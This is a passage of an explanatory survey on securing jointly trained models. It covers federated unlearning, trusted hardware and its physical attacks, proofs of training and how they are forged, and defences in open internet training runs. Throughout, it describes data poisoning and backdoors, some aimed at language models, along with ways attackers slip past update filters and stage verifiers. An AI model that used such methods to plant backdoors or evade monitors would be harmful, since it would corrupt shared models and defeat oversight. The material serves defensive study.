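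Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove a participant's influence from a jointly trained model. The exact method is to retrain without that participant, which takes as much computation as the original training and requires all the others to take part again. If the participant joined late, the others can resume from the last version before it joined. Methods that need less computation only approximate retraining. The aggregator can replay stored updates and correct them with a few new rounds, or the participants can train the model to do worse on the departing participant's data and then repair the damage. Replaying requires the aggregator to keep every participant's individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide from it.

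A hospital that expects to withdraw one day should therefore prefer separate modules, although they make the combined model larger and increase the computing needed to run it. A three-expert version of *FlexOlmo* needed 2.5 times as much computing per answer as an ordinary model trained with the same effort. Separate modules also don't help if another hospital has already distilled the combined model or fine-tuned it on its own answers, because the departed hospital's data may still affect the new version.

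### Checking that a contribution is gone

With modules, the check can be exact. Before combining the experts, the hospitals could register a digital fingerprint of each expert's file, a short code that changes if the file does. After the removal, they would compare the remaining files with the registered codes and confirm that nothing else is in the model. Anyone with a copy can do this without seeing any data.

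After approximate unlearning, there is no registered file to compare with, so the departing hospital has to test the model's behaviour. If its watermark still works, the removal has failed. A missing watermark proves little, because the others may have erased it and kept everything the model learned from the scans. The hospital could also try to extract its records or test whether particular records were used in training. It should run the same tests on a model that was not trained on its data, since even *FlexOlmo*'s public model reproduced 0.1% of documents it had not been trained on. Similar results from both models would be reassuring, but a stronger test might still find traces of the hospital's data.

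Retraining from scratch is easier to verify. The remaining hospitals could record every random choice and save the model at regular intervals. An auditor could then repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether they produce the saved versions. The auditor would need access to the hospitals' data or to machines at each site, and rounding differences between processors could prevent an exact match.

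None of these checks can show that every partner has deleted its old copy of the model.

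## Can hardware or cryptography enforce the rules of joint training?

The ten hospitals would not have to worry about leftover copies if no hospital had ever held the parameters in readable form. A trusted execution environment makes this possible because nobody outside it can read the data or models inside. With cryptographic proofs, each hospital instead trains on its own machines and then proves that it followed the rules. Either approach can replace some of the trust that a contract would otherwise need, but neither can verify that a scan is labeled correctly.

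### What the guarantees cover

The hospitals want to know that the agreed program ran, that the agreed data went into it, and that nobody saw anything they were not supposed to. Allen and colleagues call these computational integrity, data integrity and confidentiality. A tool may provide only some of them. For example, a public blockchain can show that a program ran correctly but does not by itself keep anything secret.

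Suppose hospital C changes the labels on 40 scans from "tumour" to "healthy" before training starts, then registers a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its file. The hardware checks that the agreed program is running and that the hash of C's file matches the registered one, and it keeps outsiders from seeing the scans. All three guarantees hold, but the detector still learns to miss tumours. Confidentiality also helps C, because doctors at the other hospitals can't look at the scans and notice the false labels.

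### Training inside trusted hardware

Citadel++, which Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, describe, is for a model owner with secret code and several data owners with secret data. If a software company wanted to train its detector on the ten hospitals' scans, a session would go like this:

1. Each hospital encrypts its scans, and the company encrypts its model and training code. They upload everything to ordinary cloud storage, which nobody needs to trust.
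2. The hospitals and the company check the attestation of a key service, which runs in its own trusted execution environment. They then send it their keys and the settings they have agreed on.
3. The cloud starts a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts) for each hospital. It starts one more to update the model and another to coordinate the session.
4. The key service checks the attestation and settings of these machines. If everything matches, it releases the keys and deletes its own copies, so the company cannot start a second session on the same scans without asking the hospitals again.
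5. In each round, every hospital's machine runs the company's code on a batch of scans, limits the effect of each scan and adds a random mask to the gradient. The updating machine adds up the masked gradients and changes the model.
6. Training stops when the model is accurate enough, after an agreed number of rounds, or when the session has used up its limit under differential privacy.

The coordinating machine chooses the masks $m_i$ so that they almost cancel out. Adding them to the hospitals' gradients $g_i$ gives

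$$\sum_i (g_i + m_i) = \sum_i g_i + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise, $C$ is the limit on each scan's gradient and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose three hospitals have gradients of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03, and their masks are +5.10, −8.30 and +3.21. The updating machine receives +5.12, −8.31 and +3.24. Each value reveals nothing on its own, but together they add up to 0.05, close to the true sum of 0.04. If the company colludes with all but one of the hospitals, it can subtract their gradients, but the remainder still contains all the noise.

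The hospitals cannot read the company's code, which might be written to leak scans. Citadel++ therefore runs that code in a sandbox, a process with a clean file system and no connection except to Citadel++'s public code, which applies the masks. Each round runs in a new process, so the company's code cannot collect scans across rounds.

Attestation of a protected virtual machine usually covers only what is in memory at the start, typically the firmware, so a dishonest operator could alter software loaded later. To prevent this, Citadel++ puts hashes of the operating system's core into the firmware, which checks them before it loads anything. Citadel++ also blocks remote logins.

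The published workflow ends when training stops and has no step for handing over the model. Presumably the company receives it, since the updating machine works on the company's behalf. The hospitals would have to settle beforehand who gets a key to the finished model, or they might not get a copy.

With batches of 64 examples, the sandbox made a training step 44.3% slower for a small network that reads digits, 8.8% slower for a picture classifier and 3.6% slower for a 12-layer language model. Larger models spend a larger share of their time computing gradients, so the sandbox slows them proportionally less. These figures compare protected machines with and without the sandbox, so they leave out any slowdown from the protected hardware itself. Overall, a training step in Citadel++ took about as long as one in ordinary federated learning with differential privacy, and Citadel++ was up to 543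 times as fast as Pencil, a system based on cryptography.

The noise that differential privacy adds is a more serious drawback, because it tends to reduce the accuracy of larger models trained from scratch. For this reason, Chen and colleagues trained only small networks from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained language model.

The main integrity gain for the hospitals is that no participant writes its own update. A dishonest hospital cannot send +2.91 when the others send +0.01, because the attested machine computes the update from the scans. The hospital can still falsify the scans, as in the contamination attacks by Hayes and Ohrimenko. To counter poisoning, Chen and colleagues point to a separate service that can check datasets without revealing them, and to the key service, which lets only authorised data into training. The key service would not stop Hospital C's 40 false labels, because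 they would be in an authorised file.

Hospitals also lose a way to prove ownership. A hospital that doesn't control its own training cannot write secret bits into the parameters, and differential privacy weakens any triggers it plants through its scans.

An earlier system, *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021), offered weaker protection. It assumed that all parties were curious but would follow the protocol, since "they have no incentive to hinder the training". The hospitals had to read and approve the code that handled their scans, so only the code for updating the model stayed secret. The masks cancelled out exactly, without any noise, so a company that colluded with nine hospitals could subtract their gradients and get the tenth's exactly. Citadel slowed training by a factor of less than 1.73. Its protection may be enough for partners who trust one another's conduct but have to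 keep their data apart, though it would be a poor choice for competitors.

### Tracing an error back to a contributor

If hospital C's labels get through, the others may at least want to find out later whose scans caused the errors. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed for this. The participants encrypt their records and send them to one server, where a trusted execution environment decrypts them and discards any that don't come from a registered participant. Only the network's first layers run in the trusted execution environment, which saves time. Every participant receives the finished model, with those first layers encrypted under that participant's own key.

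After training, the system runs each training example through the finished model and stores four things: the output of the second-to-last layer, $F_i$, which summarises the features the model found in the example; the label; the contributor; and a hash of the example. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system computes the same summary for the problem input, $F_{\text{test}}$, and looks for the training examples with that label and the smallest distance

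$$d_i = \|F_{\text{test}} - F_i\|$$

The contributors then hand over these few examples, and the hashes show whether they are the ones used in training. If the detector misses a tumour and the nearest training scans all came from hospital C, doctors at the other hospitals can look at those scans without seeing the rest of C's archive. Such checks could make a contract clause on damages enforceable.

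Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face recognition model with a backdoor that made it recognise anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley if the photograph had a small stamp in the corner. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine nearest training pictures were all poisoned. For a stamped photograph of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine included poisoned pictures and three pictures of women mislabelled as Buckley. Those three came from the original public dataset, in which only 49.7% of the 1,000 pictures labelled as Buckley were correct, 24.3% were clearly wrong and the rest were no longer available. The search can therefore find careless contributors as well as malicious ones.

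The evidence is still thin. The backdoored model came ready-made from another research group, so the experiment tested the search but not the whole system, and the prototype did not include remote attestation. The search also finds only the most similar examples, and similarity doesn't prove that they caused the error. An honest hospital that treats the same rare tumour might appear at the top of the list. Still, the result is much better grounds for an inspection than the false alarms of methods that look only at updates. Training slowed moderately, taking 6% to 22% longer depending on how many layers ran in the protected environment, and accuracy did not fall.

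### Physical attacks on the hardware

Citadel++, Citadel and CalTrain all assume that attackers cannot extract secrets from the hardware. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that break this assumption with an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory and its processor. Intel (2025) describes two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, gives the cost of the Battering RAM device.

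| Attack | Equipment | Protection affected | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | A device that only listens, on older memory | Intel SGX | Work out secrets from encrypted memory, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | A device costing less than €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Redirect memory addresses and reach protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000, on current memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's confidential computing | Forge Intel attestations and extract keys from protected machines |

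TEE.fail exploits the fact that server processors always encrypt the same memory content to the same scrambled text, which lets an attacker recognise repetitions. To sign an attestation, the processor fills a table with values, then looks some of them up in an order that depends on a secret number. The attacker records the scrambled entries as they are written and recognises them when they are read back. The order of the lookups reveals the secret number, which can be combined with the signature to recover the signing key. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for recording memory traffic at about $170,000.

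A key from a fully updated Intel machine let Chuang and colleagues sign attestations for computers that had no protection. In a system like Citadel++, the key service might accept such a forgery and release the hospitals' keys to a machine whose contents its operator can read. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia's protection requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own protection, so it cannot make up for a processor whose protection is broken.

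The chip makers did not promise a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives no plan for one because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel offers an additional integrity check on newer processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but it told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports an Intel spokesman's statement that full protection would significantly raise the cost of ownership. Nvidia replied that physical controls, together with controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk. The reference to TDX isn't very reassuring, since the TEE.fail attack forges TDX attestations.

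An attacker still needs physical access to the server. The hospitals should therefore not let a member host the machines, because a dishonest host would have plenty of time to install an interposer. They could use a large cloud provider with strict physical security and accept attestations only from processors on an agreed list. Chuang and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, and some operators of trusted hardware have begun to introduce them. The hospitals would then have to trust whoever runs the building again, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. The hardware is probably still worth using, because stealing data would require tampering with a server, while on an unprotected machine an administrator could just copy the files.

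Some attacks need no physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that the operator of an Intel TDX machine can use software to track which parts of memory a protected program accesses. Language models look up each word fragment in a table, so the pattern of look-ups revealed what users had typed. Training text is looked up in the same kind of table and might leak the same way, though the demonstration covered only users' prompts. Reading the table in a pattern that doesn't depend on the text would close this leak. Intel excludes such indirect leaks from TDX's protections, and Chen and colleagues exclude them from Citadel++'s guarantees.

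### Checking updates that nobody can read

Secure aggregation, used in the MELLODDY drug-discovery project, lets hospitals that train on their own machines hide their individual updates from the aggregator. Each hospital's update is masked with random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed. The aggregator then cannot run most robust averaging rules or free-rider detectors, because these compare individual updates.

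If the hospitals trust the hardware, the aggregator can run inside it, apply the median or Krum to the readable updates and release only the result. Chen and colleagues cite Papaya, a system that uses trusted execution environments for secure aggregation and serves millions of users.

Otherwise, each hospital can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is not too large. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), a hospital commits to its update and proves in zero knowledge that every number in it, or the length of the whole update, stays within a limit. This enforces the same limit as norm clipping without the aggregator having to see the update.

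Such a proof can work by splitting a number into binary digits. Suppose the hospitals allow changes from −0.08 to +0.07 for each parameter. They count in hundredths and add 8, so the allowed values become the whole numbers from 0 to 15, which are exactly the numbers that four binary digits can express. For its hidden value $v$, a hospital proves that

$$v = 8b_3 + 4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0, \qquad b_i(1-b_i) = 0 \text{ for each } i$$

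The equation on the right is true only if $b_i$ is 0 or 1. An honest update of +0.01 becomes 9, or 1001 in binary. The attacker's +2.91 becomes 299, which needs nine binary digits instead of four, so no valid proof exists. From a valid proof, the aggregator learns only that $v$ lies between 0 and 15.

*EIFFeL*, by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), allows other tests as well, such as FLTrust's requirement that an update point in roughly the same direction as one computed from trusted data. Each participant splits its update into random-looking shares and distributes them among the others, who together check the update without seeing it. The protocol leaves out updates that fail. With 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning.

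Bounded-update proofs stop the crude attack in which one scaled-up update replaces the model. They do much less against an attacker who sends +0.07 in every round, an adaptive attack like CHAMP, poisoned public text or a free-rider who sends zero, because all of these can stay within the limit. The proofs are most useful as a basic requirement for a consortium that insists on secure aggregation.

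### Proving that the training took place

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned the idea of auditing a training run by repeating parts of it into a general method. While training, a participant saves its parameters at intervals and logs which examples it used in which order. A verifier picks some intervals, starts from the saved parameters $w_t$, repeats the $k$ logged steps and accepts the interval if the result $w'_{t+k}$ is close enough to the logged one:

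$$\|w'_{t+k} - w_{t+k}\| \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for rounding differences between processors. The verifier checks the intervals with the largest changes, assuming that a forger would need large jumps to get from a random start to a stolen model. The method was meant to make forging a log require at least as much computation as training.

A thief can exploit this tolerance. Suppose it steals a model whose single parameter is 0.60 and claims to have trained it from a random start of 0.10. The thief invents 1,001 saved versions, each 0.0005 higher than the last, and reports an extremely small learning rate. When the verifier repeats a step, the parameter hardly moves, so the result is only about 0.0005 from the next saved value. With a tolerance of 0.001, every step passes, although the thief never trained anything. Halving the tolerance doesn't help much, because the thief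 can invent twice as many steps, each half as large. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack based on this principle.

A verifier could refuse implausibly small learning rates. But *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had already shown that a cheater can instead alter the training examples slightly until a step at an ordinary learning rate lands near the next invented version. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, doubt that anyone can prove such a scheme secure without a much better understanding of how neural networks learn. The verifier also needs the training examples, which hospitals could rarely share.

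Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems in *PoLO*, which combines proof of training with proof of ownership. They divide training into segments and embed a watermark in each. Each mark depends on a hash of the model at the end of the previous segment, so nobody can choose the mark before the previous segment is finished. A forger who changes an early segment changes its hash and has to replace every later mark. The whole chain serves as evidence of training, and the last mark, which is still in the finished model, serves as evidence of ownership. The verifier checks the marks instead of repeating training steps, so it doesn't need the training data.

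Verification took 1.5% to 10% of the computing that the older method needs, and the marks could be detected with 99% accuracy. Forging a chain cost 1.1 to 4 times as much as producing an honest one. This should deter someone who forges to save money, although only weakly at the low end of that range. It is less likely to deter a thief who lacks data. A company without any scans of rare tumours could not train an equally good detector at any price, so it might be willing to pay four times the cost of training for a false claim. The chain shows that somebody planted the marks in the right order, but it does not show that they trained on real scans in between.

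### What zero-knowledge proofs of training cost

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that every step of the training was correct. The participant commits to its dataset and model, then proves that the agreed procedure produces the model from the dataset, without revealing either to the verifier. The verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, because the proof covers exact whole-number arithmetic.

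Proofs of training are very slow to generate. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. Proving a single training step took about 15 minutes. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, and the proof was 1.63 megabytes, however many steps it covered.

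For a consortium with 2,000 scans, one pass through the data would take 125 steps of 16 scans, and proving it would take about 31 hours. Proving a hundred passes would take more than four months. This might be acceptable for a small detector that the hospitals train once. An eight-billion-parameter language model is 800 times as large as Kaizen's test model and needs far more steps. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still described proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer, and even those remain difficult for large language models.

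The hospitals could save effort by proving less. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to the training data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. An auditor can later ask for any computation on the committed data and get the result with a proof that it is correct. After a series of missed tumours, the other hospitals could ask how many of hospital C's scans with a certain mark in the corner were labelled "healthy". If the answer were 40 out of 40, they would have good reason to demand the scans, which a doctor would then have to examine.

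## Can a model be trained safely by strangers over the internet?

Some developers now train models with anyone who has a suitable computer and an internet connection. These participants have usually signed nothing, may live in any country, and can return under a new name after a ban, whereas ten hospitals with a signed agreement can demand one another's scans, expel a member or sue. One person can also pose as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. This weakens every defence that relies on an honest majority, because most of the accounts may belong to one person. Open training runs may also pay for contributions, which makes faking them profitable even for someone who has no use for the model.

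### How Covenant-72B scores contributions

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run of this kind. The run produced a language model with 72 billion parameters from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join without permission, and at least 70 participants contributed. Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, coordinated and paid them. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size. *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts its quality at the level of a good model from 2023 or 2024.

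In each round, every participant trained the whole model on its own machines for 20 minutes and uploaded a compressed update. A server, the validator, then chose at most 20 updates to average. It used Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had already tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gauntlet's main score is the amount by which an update $u$ lowers the model's error $L$ on some text $D$:

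$$s(u, D) = L(w, D) - L(w + \beta u, D)$$

Here $w$ stands for the current parameters and $\beta$ for a small step size. These scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator ranks the tested participants against one another and keeps a long-term rating for each.

A participant could get a good score by copying somebody else's update, or by registering several accounts and sending the same update from each. Gauntlet therefore assigns every account its own portion of the text and checks whether the update helps more there than on random text:

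$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big[s(u, D_{\text{own}}) - s(u, D_{\text{random}})\big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly the running average $\mu$ changes. The average should become positive for an honest participant and stay near zero for a copier, whose update helps about equally on both texts. The account's final score is $\mu$ times its rating, so a copier should earn almost nothing. But because only the sign of the difference counts, a copier might pass by adding a few training steps on its own portion. Neither paper tests this.

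In the 2025 version, each account's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. This should discourage people from splitting their machines among many accounts. Suppose the lowest score is zero and somebody owns ten machines. If an account with all ten machines scores 10 and an account with one machine scores 1, the large account has a weight of 100, while ten small accounts have a total weight of 10. But if ten machines only triple the score, the large account's weight is 9, and splitting pays slightly better. Squaring also doesn't deter accounts that copy successfully, since ten of them would earn ten times as much as one.

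The validator also rescales updates relative to their median length. This blocks the scaled-up updates that can replace a model under plain averaging.

### What the filters caught

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round of the Covenant run, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. Lidin and colleagues (2026) say the validator filtered out submissions that were low-quality or seemed dishonest, for instance because of suspected copying. The figures don't show how common cheating was, because they don't separate the two groups and a cap of 20 updates per round explains part of the gap.

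The controlled tests also provide limited evidence, because none of the simulated participants was trying to cheat. Lidin and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary participant, one that used twice as much text, and one that had fallen three rounds behind, and the ratings separated them correctly. In the live run with the smaller model, the validator measured the effect of five updates per round but averaged 15 into the model, so at least ten went in without this test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may escape detection altogether or do damage once before its score falls.

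A backdoor would be particularly hard to catch this way, because it doesn't have to raise the error on ordinary text. If the validator selected the same participant in every round, that participant would supply about 6% of the average and could keep renewing its backdoor.

Ownership is simple here because Covenant AI, the company that led the project, released the model under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Participants have no more rights in it than anyone else, and there is no secret copy to leak. Covenant AI did the final tuning for the chat version by itself, so users of that version have to trust the company not to have added anything.

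Participants who have no share in the model depend on the network for their reward. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, still controlled the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Unchained reports that Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's parts of the network. These are one side's claims in a dispute. However, Gauntlet's design was partly centralised in 2025, when the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of selected participants and the shared copies of the model. Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". They also want better evidence that decentralised training can compete on cost, since most projects have only shown that it is feasible.

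### Splitting a model by layers

Covenant participants needed such expensive hardware because each one held the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by cutting the model into stages of consecutive layers, much as split learning cuts it in two. Each worker holds one stage and passes intermediate results (activations) forward to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. Several workers usually hold copies of the same stage and process different text.

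An aggregator can compare a corrupted update with the others, and averaging dilutes it, but a corrupted activation enters the next worker's calculation at full strength. Robust averaging rules don't help, because there is nothing to average between stages. Suppose stage 1 doubles its input and stage 2 triples what it receives, so an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. If the worker at stage 1 sends −2 instead of 2, an honest worker at stage 2 will send −6, and anyone who checked only the second result would blame the wrong worker.

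### How SENTINEL checks the stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average $m_t$ of the activations that a stage produces, where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average over that stage's workers at step $t$:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

It does the same for gradients. The verifier then measures each worker's distance from the running average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a worker whose distance is unusual compared with recent normal distances. For example, if half of those recent distances lie between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0, the conventional rule allows 1.5 times that range on either side of the median, so the verifier would flag anything outside 0.7 to 1.3. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5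 to keep false alarms rare.

When a verifier flags a signal, it notifies later verifiers so that the workers who received the signal aren't penalized for it. The system removes a worker after five violations, or after one extreme violation, but erases one violation from a worker's record after 100 steps without a new one.

The tests measured detection by precision, the share of flagged workers who are attackers, and recall, the share of attackers whom the system flags. F1 combines them:

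$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

SENTINEL detected attackers with 83.7% precision, 92.3% recall and an F1 of 87.8% on one dataset when they used a mixture of methods. For example, a system would get these scores if there were 39 attackers and it flagged 43 workers, 36 of them attackers. Its precision would be 36/43 and its recall 36/39.

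The main tests used a model with 600 million parameters, trained in 16 stages of eight workers each. A quarter of the workers were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at the same time. Their attacks included sending constants, random numbers, old signals, reversed signals and signals with subtle noise. The table gives some of the results. Without an attack, the model's error on new text was 3.82.

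| What the attackers sent | F1 | Error with SENTINEL | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations with 30% of signs flipped | 94% | 3.84 | 4.57 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with subtle noise (95% setting) | 88% | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

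Dolatabadi and colleagues describe their F1 scores as consistently above 90% in the introduction but above 85% in the conclusion. In the main tests, F1 was above 90% for 16 of 24 attacks, 86% to 88% for four, and zero for the other four. For mixed attacks, it was 87% to 90% on three datasets. With a four-billion-parameter model, it was 80%, and nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection.

The attacks that SENTINEL missed did much less damage than the crude ones it caught. Still, an error of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay below the detection threshold can push training only a limited distance from where it would have settled. This is reassuring about general quality, but a small change could be enough for a backdoor, which the paper doesn't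 cover. An undetected attacker would also stay in the run and keep receiving any payment for taking part.

SENTINEL caught every attacker who knew the method and imitated the running average while drifting away from it. However, that attack was severe, with an error of about 7.8 when nobody checked. A more patient attacker who accepted doing less damage might be better at avoiding detection.

The design also requires many participants to be honest. These include the verifiers, the workers at the first and last stages, everyone in the first 1,000 steps, and most workers at every later stage. If the system assigns workers at random, the paper's formula gives the number of attackers it can tolerate. With 16 stages of 100 workers each, every stage keeps an honest majority with 99% probability if up to about 31% of workers are malicious. For stages of eight workers, as in the main tests, the formula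 gives no useful guarantee. False identities make an honest majority harder to assume, because the formula counts workers rather than people.

### A model that nobody holds whole

Splitting a model into stages also lets participants share ownership of it. If no participant ever has all the stages, nobody can run the model alone, and the network can sell access and divide the income among those who trained it. An attacker could try to collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

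Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to stop this by changing the parameters regularly without changing the model's answers. As in MergeLock, the changes come in pairs that cancel. One stage multiplies its outgoing parameters $V$ by a random matrix $T$, and the next multiplies its incoming parameters $U$ by the inverse:

$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

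Both stages then delete $T$. Suppose stage 1 multiplies by 2 and stage 2 by 3, for a total of 6. After a change with $T = 5$, they multiply by 10 and 0.6, and after another with $T = 0.5$, they multiply by 5 and 1.2. The total is still 6, but an attacker who copied stage 1 at the start and stage 2 at the end gets 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, and needs the missing factor of 2.5 to repair the model.

Someone who saw the same input processed at both times could work out that factor, because stage 1's output would have risen from 2 to 5. Long and colleagues argue that attackers could rarely arrange this and that the network could easily prevent it. An attacker could also retrain the mismatched stages until they fit. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. But the test mismatched every layer, so a model with a few large stages might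 take less computing to repair.

Ten thousand of these changes had almost no effect on the performance of two small models, and making one every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3%. All tests simulated the network on a single machine.

How much protection this gives depends on how many stages there are and who colludes. For language models of the usual type, the paper estimates the chance that an attacker collects a matching set as

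$$P \approx (T_c - 2)(3pR)^S$$

where $T_c$ is the number of changes, $p$ the attacker's share of all machines, $R$ the number of copies of each stage and $S$ the number of stages. With 1% of the machines, ten copies and seven stages, the chance after 1,000 changes is about 22%. With 20 stages, it is about one in 29 million. The formula treats every change as a fresh random assignment, so a real attacker would probably need longer. But it also assumes that no coalition is large enough to cover all the stages at once. Copies taken at the same moment fit together, so seven colluding workers, one at each of seven stages, could simply combine theirs.

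### Pluralis-8B in practice

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models in stages over the internet. Pluralis Research built it, and also developed SENTINEL and the unextractable models. Between May and June 2026, the team used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Volunteers and other outsiders contributed 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The run was about 63% as efficient as training in a comparable data centre, and the model's error stayed close to that of a conventional run.

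In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, the operator, Pluralis, could assemble the whole model, although they write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Pluralis operated machines at all seven stages, and outsiders could join only the middle five. Only Pluralis machines averaged the parameters of each stage, and they regularly saved copies to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues call the method collective and permissionless but acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

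A gatekeeper also controlled entry. It checked each machine's speed and software, assigned it to a stage and could exclude an account. It admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join and rejected the rest mainly because the run was full. It also turned away some modified programs, which suggests that a few people may have tried to cheat, although people also modify software for innocent reasons. A participant who controls the whole machine could probably fake a software check unless trusted hardware backs it up.

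The run is good evidence that strangers' computers can train a model in stages, but weak evidence about shared ownership. More than half of the admitted addresses joined more than once, so some of them may have held several middle stages, though never the first or last. The run also used AdamW, which is not the type of optimiser for which Long and colleagues developed their changing parameters, so it probably did not test that protection.

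### Inspecting and withdrawing such a model

The strongest objection to unextractable models is that nobody could inspect or disable their parameters, which could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. Long and colleagues, who invented these models, raise this objection themselves. They suggest that a range of participants monitor the model's behaviour together, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements.

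Monitoring the model's behaviour would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, and backdoor scanners need access to the model itself. Keeping the model secret therefore makes it harder to find hidden changes, which open training makes more likely. The participants could agree to load all the stages into a trusted execution environment for an audit, but they would have to plan for this before training.

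The copies that make the network reliable also make the model hard to withdraw. To stop the model, every worker with a copy of at least one stage would have to switch it off and delete any backup. Paid strangers in several countries have little reason to do so, and a court may be unable to reach them. Pluralis could inspect or withdraw its model much more easily because it had machines at every stage, but its contributors had to trust it not to sell the model without them.
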